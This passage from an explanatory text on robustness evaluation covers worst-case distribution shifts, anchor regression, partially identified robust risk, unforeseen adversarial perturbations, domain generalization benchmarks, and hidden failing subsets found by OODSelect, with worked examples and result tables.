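The approximation also makes the worst shift easier to find. The evaluator looks for the δ that gives the highest loss among those no longer than a bound λ. The approximate loss is a quadratic function of δ, so standard algorithms can quickly find its maximum within the bound, even when it curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. A weighted estimate of the loss can have many separate peaks, and in general no efficient method is known for finding the highest.

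### Synthetic faces

Thams and colleagues compared the two approaches on a classifier that predicts gender from images of faces. They needed images from the shifted distributions to know the true effect of each shift, so they trained an image generator on the CelebA portraits. It produced faces from nine yes-or-no attributes, such as being young, bald or smiling. One of these, gender, was the label. The probability of each of the other eight could shift separately for each combination of the attributes that influence it, which gave 31 shift parameters. The bound was λ = 2, which allows all 31 log-odds to move by 0.36 at once, or one of them to move by 2.

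The team drew 100 validation sets of 1,000 images and searched each for the worst shift, once by approximation and once by reweighting. The classifier's accuracy was 91.2% on the original distribution. It fell to an average of 87.4% under the shifts found by approximation and 88.9% under those found by reweighting. The approximation found the more damaging shift in 96% of the runs and took 0.01 seconds on average, compared with 2.14 seconds for reweighting.

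One typical shift raised the share of older women who are bald from 4.7% to 10.9% and lowered the share of young women who wear lipstick from 92.4% to 86.8%. This suggests the classifier relies on baldness and lipstick to recognise gender. None of 400 random shifts of the same length lowered the classifier's accuracy as much.

Reweighting was also much too pessimistic about the shifts it selected. It predicted an accuracy of 82.1% where the true figure was 88.9%. The search favours shifts whose estimated loss happens to be too high, which is the winner's curse again. The problem became severe for larger bounds:

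| Bound λ | Found by approximation: true accuracy | Estimated by approximation | Estimated by reweighting | Found by reweighting: true accuracy | Estimated by reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.4% | 86.3% | 86.3% | 88.9% | 82.1% |
| 4 | 81.2% | 79.8% | 79.5% | 83.0% | 67.0% |
| 6 | 73.6% | 71.1% | 71.5% | 74.6% | 46.3% |
| 8 | 68.1% | 60.1% | 65.8% | 67.0% | 26.4% |
| 10 | 64.8% | 46.6% | 62.5% | 59.6% | 13.0% |

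For shifts found by approximation, the two estimates were about equally accurate at bounds of 2 and 4, but reweighting was more accurate from 6 upwards. Its average estimate for these shifts was never more than about 2.5 points off. At bounds of 8 and 10, reweighting found the more damaging shifts. Since neither search is guaranteed to find the true worst case, an evaluator should treat the accuracy under the worst shift found as an upper bound on worst-case accuracy.

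The bound is open to the same criticism as the radius of a divergence ball. With 31 parameters, few people could say whether λ = 2 or λ = 6 gives a realistic shift. The advantage is that the evaluator can translate the resulting shift into ordinary percentages, such as the share of older women who are bald, and judge whether they are plausible.

### Situations missing from the data

Conditional subpopulations and parametric shifts, like the worst-subpopulation loss, only reweight existing observations, so they cannot cover cases that never occur in the data. Rare cases are also a problem, because a few observations must represent every similar case after the shift. If the hospital in the diagnostic example had tested only one child, that child would represent all the children tested at the next hospital.

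The same limit applies to anything the evaluator has not recorded. In the face experiment, baldness and lipstick could become more or less common, but the images for a given set of attributes always came from the same generator. The results therefore don't cover a new camera or different lighting.

A Wasserstein ball can include new images of this kind. The evaluator can run the classifier on them but can't compute a loss until someone supplies the correct labels.

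## Shifts in directions the training data never showed

Suppose a model predicts machine faults, and its data come from factories at 20 and 25 degrees. Reweighting these data cannot show how well the model would work in a factory at 35 degrees, so the evaluator has to assume something about what happens above 25. Evaluators usually assume that future inputs will shift in directions in which the data already vary, though perhaps further. A *direction* is a way inputs can change, such as rising heat, rising humidity, or a combination of the two.

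For linear models, this assumption makes it possible to compute a worst case from existing data. It gives no protection if the next factory is at 25 degrees but far more humid than any in the data.

### Further along a known direction

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, study models that predict a number Y from inputs X, with squared error as the loss. The data come from several environments, such as laboratories or time periods, and a variable A, the *anchor*, records the environment of each example. One of their examples has two batches of data, coded A = 1 and A = −1:

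$$X = A + H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y.$$

H and the two ε terms are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. H is a *hidden confounder* because it raises both X and Y and nobody records it. Intervening to raise X by 1 raises Y by 1. But within either batch, Y is on average 2 higher for each extra unit of X, because H also tends to be higher when X is higher.

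A linear model predicts Y as βX. If a future batch shifts X by v, the model's expected squared error is

$$(1-\beta)^2v^2 + (1-\beta)^2 + (3-\beta)^2 + 1 .$$

| Weight β | No shift | Shift of 1, as in the data | Shift of 2.24 | Shift of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, the slope within each batch | 3.00 | 4.00 | 8.00 | 28.00 |
| 1.67, ordinary least squares | 3.22 | 3.67 | 5.44 | 14.33 |
| 1.29, anchor regression with γ = 5 | 4.02 | 4.10 | 4.43 | 6.06 |
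| 1, the causal effect | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

With the causal weight of 1, the prediction and Y move together, so the error is the same however far X shifts. When shifts are small, this error is high compared with that of other weights, and the causal weight becomes the best of the four only for shifts above about 3.46.

Anchor regression chooses a weight for shifts up to a given size. Let r = Y − β⊤X be the model's error on an example, with its sign. For any linear model β, Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that

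$$\sup_{v \in C_\gamma} \mathbb{E}_v[r^2] = \mathbb{E}\big[(r-\mathbb{E}[r\mid A])^2\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{E}[r\mid A])^2\big].$$

The set $C_\gamma$ contains shifts in the same directions as those in the data and up to √γ times as large. The first term on the right is the spread of the errors within environments. The second is the square of each environment's average error, averaged over environments. In the example, ordinary least squares has an average error of −0.67 in one batch and 0.67 in the other. The squares average 0.44 and the spread within batches is 3.22, so the worst case at γ = 5 is 3.22 + 5 × 0.44 = 5.44. This is the figure in the table for a shift of √5, or 2.24.

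The evaluator can therefore compute the worst case without any data from the shifted batch or any knowledge of how H works. Anchor regression trains a model by minimising the right-hand side, but the equation holds for every β, so the evaluator can also use it to score a linear model that someone else has trained. *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) points out that the shifted data need not record the anchor.

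The guarantee also covers shifts in Y or in the hidden variable, provided the environments in the data already differ in that way. In a second example, where the hidden variable shifts, the causal weight does worse than ordinary least squares at every shift size. A model that relies on causal knowledge about X is protected against changes in X but can still fail when something else changes.

The result does not cover other directions. Two batches that differ only in the average of X reveal one direction, and seven environments that differ only in their averages reveal at most six. *Distributionally Robust Risk Evaluation with Low-Rank Perturbations* (2026) derives bounds on how much worst-case loss an evaluator misses by allowing shifts only in chosen directions. The directions that matter most depend on the loss and on the permitted size of the shift. They need not be the ones in which the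 data vary most, so a large and varied dataset can still lack the direction in which a particular model is weakest.

### Data that fit more than one answer

Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, ask what an evaluator can still say when a future shift includes new directions. Their model for environment e is

$$X_e = A_e + \eta, \qquad Y_e = \beta^{*\top}X_e + \xi .$$

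Here $A_e$ is the environment's shift, η is the ordinary variation in the inputs, and ξ is everything else that affects Y. A hidden confounder can make η and ξ correlated. The true effects β* and the distribution of η and ξ are the same in every environment, so environments differ only in $A_e$. One environment, the *reference environment*, has no shift.

Comparing an environment with the reference reveals part of β*. Subtracting one average product of X and Y from the other leaves

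$$\mathbb{E}[X_eY_e] - \mathbb{E}[X_0Y_0] = \mathbb{E}[A_eA_e^\top]\,\beta^* .$$

The confounding is the same in both environments, so it cancels when we take the difference. The difference determines β* along every direction in which $A_e$ varied. These directions span a space S. The part of β* inside S, written $\beta_S$, is *identified*, meaning that the observed distributions determine it uniquely, but they do not determine the rest of β*.

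For example, suppose a model predicts the activity of one gene from the activity of two others. Experiments have reduced the first gene's activity but never changed the second's. In untreated cells, the target gene is 0.5 units more active for each extra unit of the second gene. The second gene may raise the target by 0.5 per unit. Or it may lower the target by 1 per unit, while an unmeasured gene raises both of them by enough to produce the same pattern. These explanations are *observationally equivalent*, meaning they imply the same averages, variances and correlations in the data collected so far. But if an experiment raised the second gene by 3 units, the target would rise by 1.5 under the first explanation and fall by 3 under the second.

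Write θ for one complete explanation, consisting of the effects and the confounding. For a given θ, the *robust risk* of a model is its highest expected loss over the permitted shifts. The data identify this risk if every explanation that fits them gives the same value. Otherwise the risk is *partially identified*, which means that the data narrow it to a set of values. Kostin and colleagues propose reporting the highest value in the set, the *worst-case robust risk*:

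$$\mathfrak{R}(\beta) = \sup_{\theta\ \text{fits the data}}\ \ \sup_{Q\ \text{permitted under}\ \theta} \mathbb{E}_Q\big[(Y-\beta^\top X)^2\big].$$

The inner supremum is the kind of worst case computed in earlier sections. The outer supremum covers what the data do not determine about the world, and collecting more data from the same environments would not reduce it.

### The formula and its penalty for unseen directions

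To limit the shifts, the evaluator chooses a strength γ for the seen directions and γ′ for the unseen ones. The matrix $M_{\text{seen}}$ describes the seen directions and their relative sizes. The columns of the matrix R are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that point in the unseen directions under consideration. The worst-case robust risk is then

$$\mathfrak{R}(\beta) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_0\big[(Y-\beta^\top X)^2\big]}_{\text{reference risk}} + \underbrace{\gamma\,(\beta_S-\beta)^\top M_{\text{seen}}(\beta_S-\beta)}_{\text{seen directions}} + \underbrace{\gamma'\big(C_{\ker} + \lVert R^\top\beta\rVert\big)^2}_{\text{unseen directions}} .$$

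The *reference risk* is the expected loss with no shift. The middle term compares the model's weights with the identified effects, and it is zero if they match in every seen direction.

In the last term, $R^\top\beta$ contains the model's weights in the unseen directions, and the double bars give their overall length. $C_{\ker}$ is the largest possible length of the true effects that the data cannot reveal. To calculate it, the evaluator assumes that the whole vector β* has length at most C, and takes

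$$C_{\ker} = \sqrt{C^2-\lVert\beta_S\rVert^2}.$$

If the first gene has an identified effect of 0.75 and C is 1.25, then $C_{\ker}$ is 1.

The last term adds the two lengths because the model's weights and the true effects may point in opposite directions. A shift of squared size γ′ in an unseen direction adds γ′ times the squared difference between the true effect and the model's weight. If the weight is 0.5 and the true effect can be anything from −1 to 1, the largest difference is 1.5. A model that relies on the second gene therefore has two sources of error, since Y may move in a way the model doesn't predict and the model's prediction may move the wrong way.

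Expanding the square gives $\gamma'\left(C_{\ker}^2 + 2C_{\ker}\lVert R^\top\beta\rVert + \lVert R^\top\beta\rVert^2\right)$. No model can avoid the first term. The last term is ridge regression's penalty on large weights. Rothenhäusler and colleagues show that a ridge penalty alone gives the worst case for random measurement error in the inputs. This fits the formula because measurement error changes X without changing Y, as if the unseen effects were known to be zero.

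As shifts get stronger, the lowest achievable worst-case error levels off in a known direction but keeps growing in an unseen one. In the anchor example, where the direction is known, it is 3.67 at γ = 1, 4.43 at γ = 5 and 4.96 at γ = 100. It never passes 5, because a model that uses the causal weight is unaffected by the shift. In an unseen direction, nobody knows the causal effect, so this weight isn't available. Every model then has a penalty of at least $\gamma' C_{\ker}^2$, which grows in proportion to γ′.

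### Two models compared

In the two-gene example with $C_{\ker}$ = 1, suppose two models differ only in the weight they give the second gene. Model A gives it a weight of 0.5 and model B a weight of 0, and model A's reference risk is 0.3 lower. The penalties are 2.25γ′ for model A and γ′ for model B. At γ′ = 0.1 they are 0.225 and 0.1, a difference smaller than 0.3, so model A is better. At γ′ = 4 they are 9 and 4, so model B is better. The models tie when 1.25γ′ = 0.3, which is at γ′ = 0.24.

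A weight between the two can do better than either. Suppose the genes are uncorrelated in the reference environment, 0.5 is the best weight there, and the second gene has a variance of 1.2, which makes model A's advantage exactly 0.3. The table shows how much each model's risk exceeds model A's risk in the reference environment.

| Unseen shift γ′ | Model A, weight 0.5 | Model B, weight 0 | Best weight | Risk with best weight |
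|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 1.35 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 9.00 | 4.30 | 0 | 4.30 |

The best model does not use the second gene when γ′ is 0.6 or higher. Kostin and colleagues prove more generally that when unseen shifts are large enough, the best model does not use information in the unseen directions. An ordinary test would always rank model A first because it measures only the reference risk.

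Ordinary regression and anchor regression generally keep some weight in the unseen directions, so their worst-case robust risk grows faster than necessary. Anchor regression is optimal only in the limit where unseen shifts vanish. The team confirmed this in simulations with 15 inputs and seven environments, whose averages revealed six directions of shift. When future shifts stayed within those six, the error of anchor regression levelled off while that of ordinary regression kept rising. Both errors rose steeply when the shifts included two new directions.

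### Switching off genes

Kostin and colleagues then tested the idea on measurements of gene activity in single cells. Biologists had reduced the activity of one gene at a time and measured the resulting cells, along with 10,691 untreated ones. From 28 genes that are always active in untreated cells, the team built 28 prediction problems, each predicting one gene's activity from that of the three genes most strongly related to it.

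Each training set combined the untreated cells with only 20 cells in which one of the three input genes was turned down. The test sets mixed other cells that had the same gene turned down with cells that had one of the other two turned down. Cells with these unseen interventions made up 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the test set. To vary the strength of the shift, the team first used only the treated cells closest to the average untreated cell, then gradually added more distant ones.

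The comparison included ordinary regression, anchor regression, two other methods that use differences between environments (DRIG and invariant causal prediction), and a new method that minimised an estimate of the worst-case robust risk. With no unseen interventions, anchor regression and DRIG had the lowest errors, as the theory predicts. Once the test cells included some unseen interventions, both did worse than ordinary regression. The new method did best, and its lead grew with the share of unseen interventions. Its error stayed fairly stable as the shifts became stronger, while the errors of the earlier robust methods rose considerably.

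The change in ranking matters most for evaluation, because someone who tested these methods only on the intervention in the training data would have chosen anchor regression or DRIG, both of which did worse than ordinary regression after the first new kind of intervention.

The success of the new method is harder to interpret. The team set $C_{\ker}$ to 1 and the shift strength to 50 for all 28 problems. At that strength, the method probably gives little weight to the two genes that the training data never shifted. Part of its advantage may come simply from relying less on those genes, and a comparison with ridge regression would have helped show how much. Each reported error also averages over 84 cases (28 target genes with three training sets each), so a method can have the lowest average error and still fail badly on particular target genes.

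### Assumptions behind the formula

The formula depends on linearity, which the team names as its main limitation. It also requires each shift to add to the inputs while leaving the effects β* unchanged. The factory model would break this condition if heat changed how strongly humidity causes machine faults. The model also excludes shifts that act directly on Y or on the hidden confounder, which anchor regression allows.

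The bound C has to come from outside the data, because the data contain no information about effects in unseen directions. The worst-case robust risk can be infinite without a bound, and when there is one, the risk depends heavily on its value. If $C_{\ker}$ were 2 instead of 1, the penalties at γ′ = 4 would be 25 and 16 instead of 9 and 4, and model B would overtake model A at γ′ = 0.13. The length of β* also changes with the units of measurement, so the evaluator has to put the inputs on comparable scales before applying a single bound.

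Evaluators must judge which directions count as seen, because chance makes every direction in a finite sample appear to vary a little between environments. An evaluator who counts them all as seen will report a risk that is too low. To avoid this, the evaluator must either know how many directions really shifted or treat those with very little variation as unseen.

For these reasons, the formula is better for comparing models over a range of C and γ′ than for producing one reliable number. Kostin and colleagues expect similar results when shifts are linear in a smaller set of hidden features, a setting that might one day cover images. Nobody can yet write down β* or S for a large image or language model. For these models, evidence about unseen directions comes from experiments that make a model robust to one list of changes and test it on others.

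### From known perturbations to unknown ones

Early experiments of this kind used *adversarial attacks*, small changes to an image that an algorithm computes to make a classifier fail. A common defence is *adversarial training*, which trains the classifier on attacked images. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) defines adversarial risk as the average, over images x, of the highest loss in N(x), the set of all altered versions of x that an attacker can produce. An attack is unforeseen if the attacker's set contains everything the developer prepared for and more. The risk measured on the developer's smaller set is therefore a lower bound on the real risk.

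Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, measured how large the difference can be. They trained 48 image classifiers against eight kinds of attack. To score a classifier against an attack, they added up its accuracy at six attack sizes and expressed the sum as a percentage of the total achieved by the best training against that same attack. A score of 100 means the two totals are equal. The table covers classifiers trained to resist *L∞ attacks*, which may alter every pixel by up to a fixed amount. The other six attacks include artificial fog, snow and warping.

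| Largest pixel change in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Score on L∞ attacks | Average score on six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Some robustness carried over, since the score on the other attacks tripled between the first row and the third. Beyond the third row, stronger training raised the score on L∞ attacks from 72.1 to 88.1 but lowered the score on the others from 42.3 to 31.8. A developer who tested only the familiar L∞ attacks would have kept strengthening the training, making the model less robust to the others. Testing an unfamiliar attack at only one strength can also mislead. One classifier seemed to resist mild warping but failed when the warping was stronger.

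In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compared synthetic changes, such as added noise and blur, with natural shifts, which are differences between real collections of photographs. They evaluated 204 classifiers under 213 test conditions. Classifiers that score higher on the ordinary test usually do better on shifted images too, so the team measured *effective robustness*, which is a model's accuracy on shifted images minus the accuracy that its ordinary test score would predict. They made this prediction using a line fitted to 78 models with standard training.

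Effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a newly collected copy of a standard photo test, had a correlation of only 0.24 with accuracy on synthetically corrupted images and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks. Training on much more data helped most, but the best of these models reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 only from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

There were exceptions. Adversarially trained models had positive effective robustness to small changes between neighbouring video frames, although their accuracy there was usually no higher than that of comparable standard models. On a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, one adversarially trained model improved in both effective robustness and accuracy. Single corruptions such as blur or changed brightness also predicted robustness to some natural shifts better than the average over all corruptions did. *Using Synthetic Corruptions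 to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) likewise found selections of corruptions that predict natural robustness better than the usual benchmarks. A synthetic test can thus be a useful proxy, but the evaluator needs data from the natural shift to choose one.

### Recent tests on larger models

Noise and blur are no longer new directions for models trained on web images. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, found pictures with the standard corruptions in LAION, a huge public collection of web images. They therefore designed six distortions that are unlikely to occur online, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with unrelated image patches. One large classifier correctly labeled 99.8% of undistorted images in a 16-category task. The team tested it on the distortions, trained it further on other images with the same distortions,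 and tested it again.

| Distortion | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Patches ("stickers") | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Digital glitches | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 88.2% | 97.8% |

The distorted images evidently still contained enough information to classify most of them, so much of the original shortfall came from unfamiliarity. However, the retrained model may have learned to rely on artefacts of the distortions that no person would use.

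The team also tested 19 people in a laboratory, and the best of the 58 models matched or beat the best person on most distortions. The team set the hardest levels by adjusting the distortions until either people or a standard model could only guess. Low average accuracy on this test therefore doesn't mean that the models failed to generalise, and it is less alarming than the same figure would be on ordinary photographs. The wide differences between models are more informative, because many of the same models score almost equally well on the older corruptions.

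Tests from 2026 also cover models that combine images with language, and those that control robots as well. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) found that mild versions of some distortions did more damage than severe versions of others. On one set of questions about images, a mild glass-like blur lowered accuracy by 8 points. An evaluator who limits only the size of a perturbation can therefore miss the direction that does the most damage.

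Two studies from April 2026 tested whether robustness training helps with kinds of changes left out of that training. *RemoteShield* (2026) describes a model that finds objects in satellite images from written requests. After training on other perturbations, it also did better than its base model when some English letters in the requests were replaced by identical-looking Cyrillic ones. *STRONG-VLA* (2026) trained robot-control models on a set of altered images and instructions. The gains carried over consistently to new kinds of text changes, but only to a limited extent to new visual ones. Text changes may have more in common with one another than visual changes do, though two studies are too few to establish that.

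*LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tested seven robot-control models in November 2026. The models succeeded in 79% to 97% of undisturbed tasks and in 40% to 63% of disturbed ones. The disturbances changed the models' ranking, although the published ratios imply that the best and the worst kept their places. Blocking part of the camera's view did the most damage, cutting success rates to a third of normal on average. Delaying the robot's actions hurt all seven models by similar amounts, but other disturbances affected some models far more than others, so a good score on one of those is weak evidence of how a model will handle the rest.

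### Methods built for new domains

Developers have proposed many training methods for data from unfamiliar sources, which this field calls *domains*. These methods usually look for patterns that hold in every training domain, in the hope that the patterns will also hold in a new one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) introduced DomainBed in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They tested nine training methods, including ordinary training, on seven collections of images. They hid one domain at a time, such as cartoons or photographs from one location, and trained on the others. The experiment involved 45,900 neural networks.

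The researchers compared three ways of choosing each method's settings. The last two columns of the table cover coloured digits, a collection in which a digit's colour is a clue to its label in some domains and misleading in another. IRM is the pattern-seeking method from the earlier study of satellite images.

| Images used to choose the settings | Ordinary training, all collections | Best other method, all collections | Ordinary training, coloured digits | IRM, coloured digits |
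|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the training domains | 67.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| From a training domain held out in turn | 63.8% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| From the test domain itself | 68.9% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, possibly because nothing in the training domains showed which settings would produce a more robust model. On the coloured digits, IRM was almost 12 points better than ordinary training when the researchers chose its settings using images from the test domain, but no better when they used images like those in training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that each method assumes that something different stays constant across domains, and that nobody can test this assumption before seeing the new domain.

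In later work, Kostin and colleagues note that such methods often do no better than ordinary training, and attribute much of this to risks that cannot be identified from the training domains. Their gene experiment supports this explanation, since the robust methods led on interventions seen in training but fell behind on unseen ones. The earlier satellite-image study is also consistent with it, because training with IRM did not raise accuracy on the later images.

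What counts as a new domain has also changed. Cartoons and sketches were unfamiliar to a classifier trained only on photographs, but Li, Klein and colleagues cite evidence that test sets built on such changes of style overlap with LAION, a web-scraped dataset. A model trained on web data can do well on these test sets because it has seen many similar pictures, in which case the score measures performance on a kind of shift that the training data already covered.

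An evaluator should therefore report results on familiar and unfamiliar changes separately, as the gene experiment did. This is difficult for a commercial model, because developers rarely publish everything they trained on. Newly invented distortions avoid the problem until developers train on them, so LAION-C asks that nobody use it for training except to analyse models.

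## Failing subsets hidden inside test sets

Evaluators usually average the results of tests on new domains too, and a high average can hide a subset of the new data on which the better models do worse. If nobody recorded what the failing examples have in common, an evaluator can find them only by searching through the test results, but a thorough search also turns up meaningless subsets.

### Accuracy on the line

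*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models' accuracy on data like their training data (*in-distribution*, or ID, accuracy) with their accuracy on shifted data. Models with higher ID accuracy were also more accurate on shifted data, and plotting one accuracy against the other put the models close to a straight line. This pattern, *accuracy on the line*, held for satellite images, wildlife photographs and variants of two standard photo collections, whatever the models' architecture, training time or amount of training data. It was weaker for some artificial distortions and for tissue slides from new hospitals.

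The line is straight on a *probit* scale, which replaces an accuracy with the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. If $\Phi^{-1}$ stands for this conversion, the pattern holds when some constant a and small number ε satisfy

$$\big|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)) - a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f))\big| \le \varepsilon$$

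for every model f. With a = 1.25 and no deviation, a model with 84% ID accuracy has 79% OOD accuracy, and a model with 98% has 95%.

Many researchers concluded that raising ID accuracy also raises OOD accuracy. They also took the line as evidence that spurious correlations rarely matter in practice. A *spurious correlation* is a pattern that helps a model on its training distribution and hurts it elsewhere, such as the link between waterbirds and water backgrounds. If high ID accuracy often came from such patterns, the models with the highest ID accuracy should do worse on shifted data, and the line should slope downwards.

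That reasoning can fail when the OOD data are a mixture, as in this invented example:

| | ID accuracy | On 70% of the OOD data | On the other 30% | On all OOD data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 70% | 60% | 67% |
| Model B | 90% | 85% | 45% | 73% |

Model B performs better than the other model both in distribution and on the OOD data as a whole, so plotting the two models' OOD performance against their in-distribution performance gives a rising line. But Model B performs 15 points worse on 30% of the OOD data.

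### Searching for a subset that reverses the line

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched seven standard test sets for subsets like that 30%. Their method, OODSelect, needs no information about the examples except which models get them right:

1. Train many models on the same ID data. The team trained between 710 and 4,200 per dataset, using more than 35 architectures and varying the pre-training, starting weights and settings.
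2. Measure each model's accuracy on new ID examples, and record for every OOD example whether each model gets it right.
3. Choose a subset size S and look for the S examples with the lowest correlation, across models, between ID accuracy and accuracy on the subset.
4. Compute the correlation again on models that played no part in the search.

Nobody can try every subset in step 3. There are more than $10^{1000}$ ways to choose 1,000 of the 6,122 wildlife photographs in one of the test sets. OODSelect instead gives each example j a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1 and adjusts all the weights in small steps to minimise

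$$\operatorname{corr}\big(a,\,b(s)\big) + \lambda\Big(S-\sum_j s_j\Big)^2, \qquad b_i(s) = \frac{\sum_j s_j Z_{ij}}{\sum_j s_j}.$$

Here $a_i$ is the ID accuracy of model i, $Z_{ij}$ is 1 if the model gets example j right and 0 if not, and $b_i(s)$ is its accuracy on the weighted examples. The correlation uses both accuracies on the probit scale. The second term keeps the total weight close to S. The method may not find the lowest possible correlation, so a worse subset may exist.

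A short calculation shows which examples end up in the subset. Leaving the probit scale aside, the covariance between ID accuracy and subset accuracy is the average of the covariances for the individual examples, and for example j that covariance is

$$p_j(1-p_j)\,\big(\bar a_{\text{right}} - \bar a_{\text{wrong}}\big),$$

where $p_j$ is the share of models that get the example right. The two averages are the mean ID accuracies of the models that get it right and of those that get it wrong. An example pulls the correlation down when the models that fail on it are, on average, the better ones. An example that every model gets wrong contributes nothing, however hard it is.

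For each test set, the table gives the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower, the team's threshold for a reversed line. The last two columns are for control subsets of the same size, one chosen at random and one made up of the examples that the most models got wrong.

| OOD test set | Models | Correlation, all examples | Largest reversed subset | Correlation on it | Random subset | Hardest examples |
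|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 1,800 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 710 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 944 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Everyday objects from another photo collection | 4,200 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | 0.94 | −0.23 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 944 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
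| Wildlife at another camera location | 2,980 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | 0.90 | −0.22 |
| Sketches of objects | 2,804 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.79 | 0.19 |

Smaller subsets often had much stronger reversals. On 30,000 of the chest X-rays, the correlation was −0.99. The results for hospital 5 and the sketches are less convincing because the *rank correlation*, which uses only the order of the models, was positive on both (0.28 and 0.35). A few models with extreme accuracies may have produced the negative correlations. However, both measures were negative on a subset of 15,000 slides from hospital 5.

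### Could the search have produced these subsets by chance?

A search over so many subsets will always find one with a negative correlation on the models used in the search. Imagine 1,000 models and 10,000 examples, where every right answer is pure luck and has nothing to do with a model's ID accuracy. About half of the examples will still have a slightly negative correlation with ID accuracy, by an average of 0.025. If the evaluator keeps the S examples that do, out of 2S, and there are N models, the correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on the subset is about

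$$-\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\pi N/(2S)}},$$

which is −0.87 for N = 1,000 and S = 5,000. The tiny chance correlations all point the same way, so they add up, while the rest of the noise averages out.

Comparing with a random subset does not protect against this error. In the imaginary data, a random subset has a correlation near zero, so the −0.87 would look like a real effect. A fairer baseline comes from shuffling the ID accuracies among the models and repeating the same search, which shows how low the correlation can get by chance.

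Measuring the correlation on models that weren't used in the search answers the objection more directly. In the imaginary data, the expected correlation on such models is zero, with a standard error of about 0.07 for 200 models. Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of their models for the search, 20% to choose its settings and the remaining 20% to calculate the correlations in the table, so this kind of luck can't explain values such as −0.96.

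Models with similar architectures may make the same mistakes, so the new models may not be fully independent of the old ones. The team therefore repeated the test with separate model families, for example by excluding ResNets from either the search or the final test. For the chest X-rays, the strength of the correlation changed, but the reversal remained.

### Hard examples, wrong labels and easy filler

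Results on new models confirm that better models score lower on a subset, but this may be because the subset is hard rather than because of a spurious correlation. As a control, the last column of the table gives the correlations for equally large sets of the hardest examples. For the comments and the X-rays, these were strongly positive, which makes difficulty an unlikely explanation. The control is less conclusive for the everyday objects and the wildlife photographs, where the correlations for the hardest examples came within 0.2 of those for the selected ones. The contrast is clearer in smaller subsets. For example, on 1,000 wildlife photographs the correlation was −0.77 for the selected examples and −0.24 for the hardest.

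Wrong labels in the test set are harder to rule out. Better models will score lower on mislabelled images because right answers are counted as mistakes, and new models will show the same reversal. Salaudeen and colleagues say that the hardest examples always have a correlation near zero, and infer that their method distinguishes spurious correlations from label noise. But their results include correlations of −0.44 for the 7,500 hardest X-rays and −0.51 for the 500 hardest slides from hospital 5, which is what label errors would produce. Asking doctors to reread a sample of the selected images would help show whether label errors are the cause.

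A reversed subset can also be large even when the better models do worse on only a small part of it. Suppose accuracy on 1,000 images falls from 60% for the weakest model to 40% for the strongest. If we add 9,000 images that every model gets right, accuracy on all 10,000 is 96% for the weakest model and 94% for the strongest, and the correlation (on the ordinary scale) is unchanged. Jarvis, in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6 to 75% of new data. A correlation of −0.46 over 77% of the X-rays is a weaker result. It means that better models tended to have lower average accuracy on those images, but it doesn't show that the best model came last or that most of the patients were worse off. Anyone who reports such a subset should give the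 accuracies as well as the correlation.

The team also checked whether the examples in a subset belong together. It ran the search separately for each subset size, and the resulting subsets overlapped more than random ones would. This is weak evidence, because searches that use the same models would keep choosing the same examples even in pure noise. The medical records are more informative. Sex, race and the presence of medical devices differed significantly between the selected X-rays and the full set, and the share with a condition in the category "pleural other" was 68% in the selected X-rays and 61% in the full set. The share with no finding barely changed (39% and 38%), so picking more healthy or more sick patients does not by itself explain the reversal. Still, a doctor could not identify the patients at risk from a seven-point difference in a condition that most of the full set shares.

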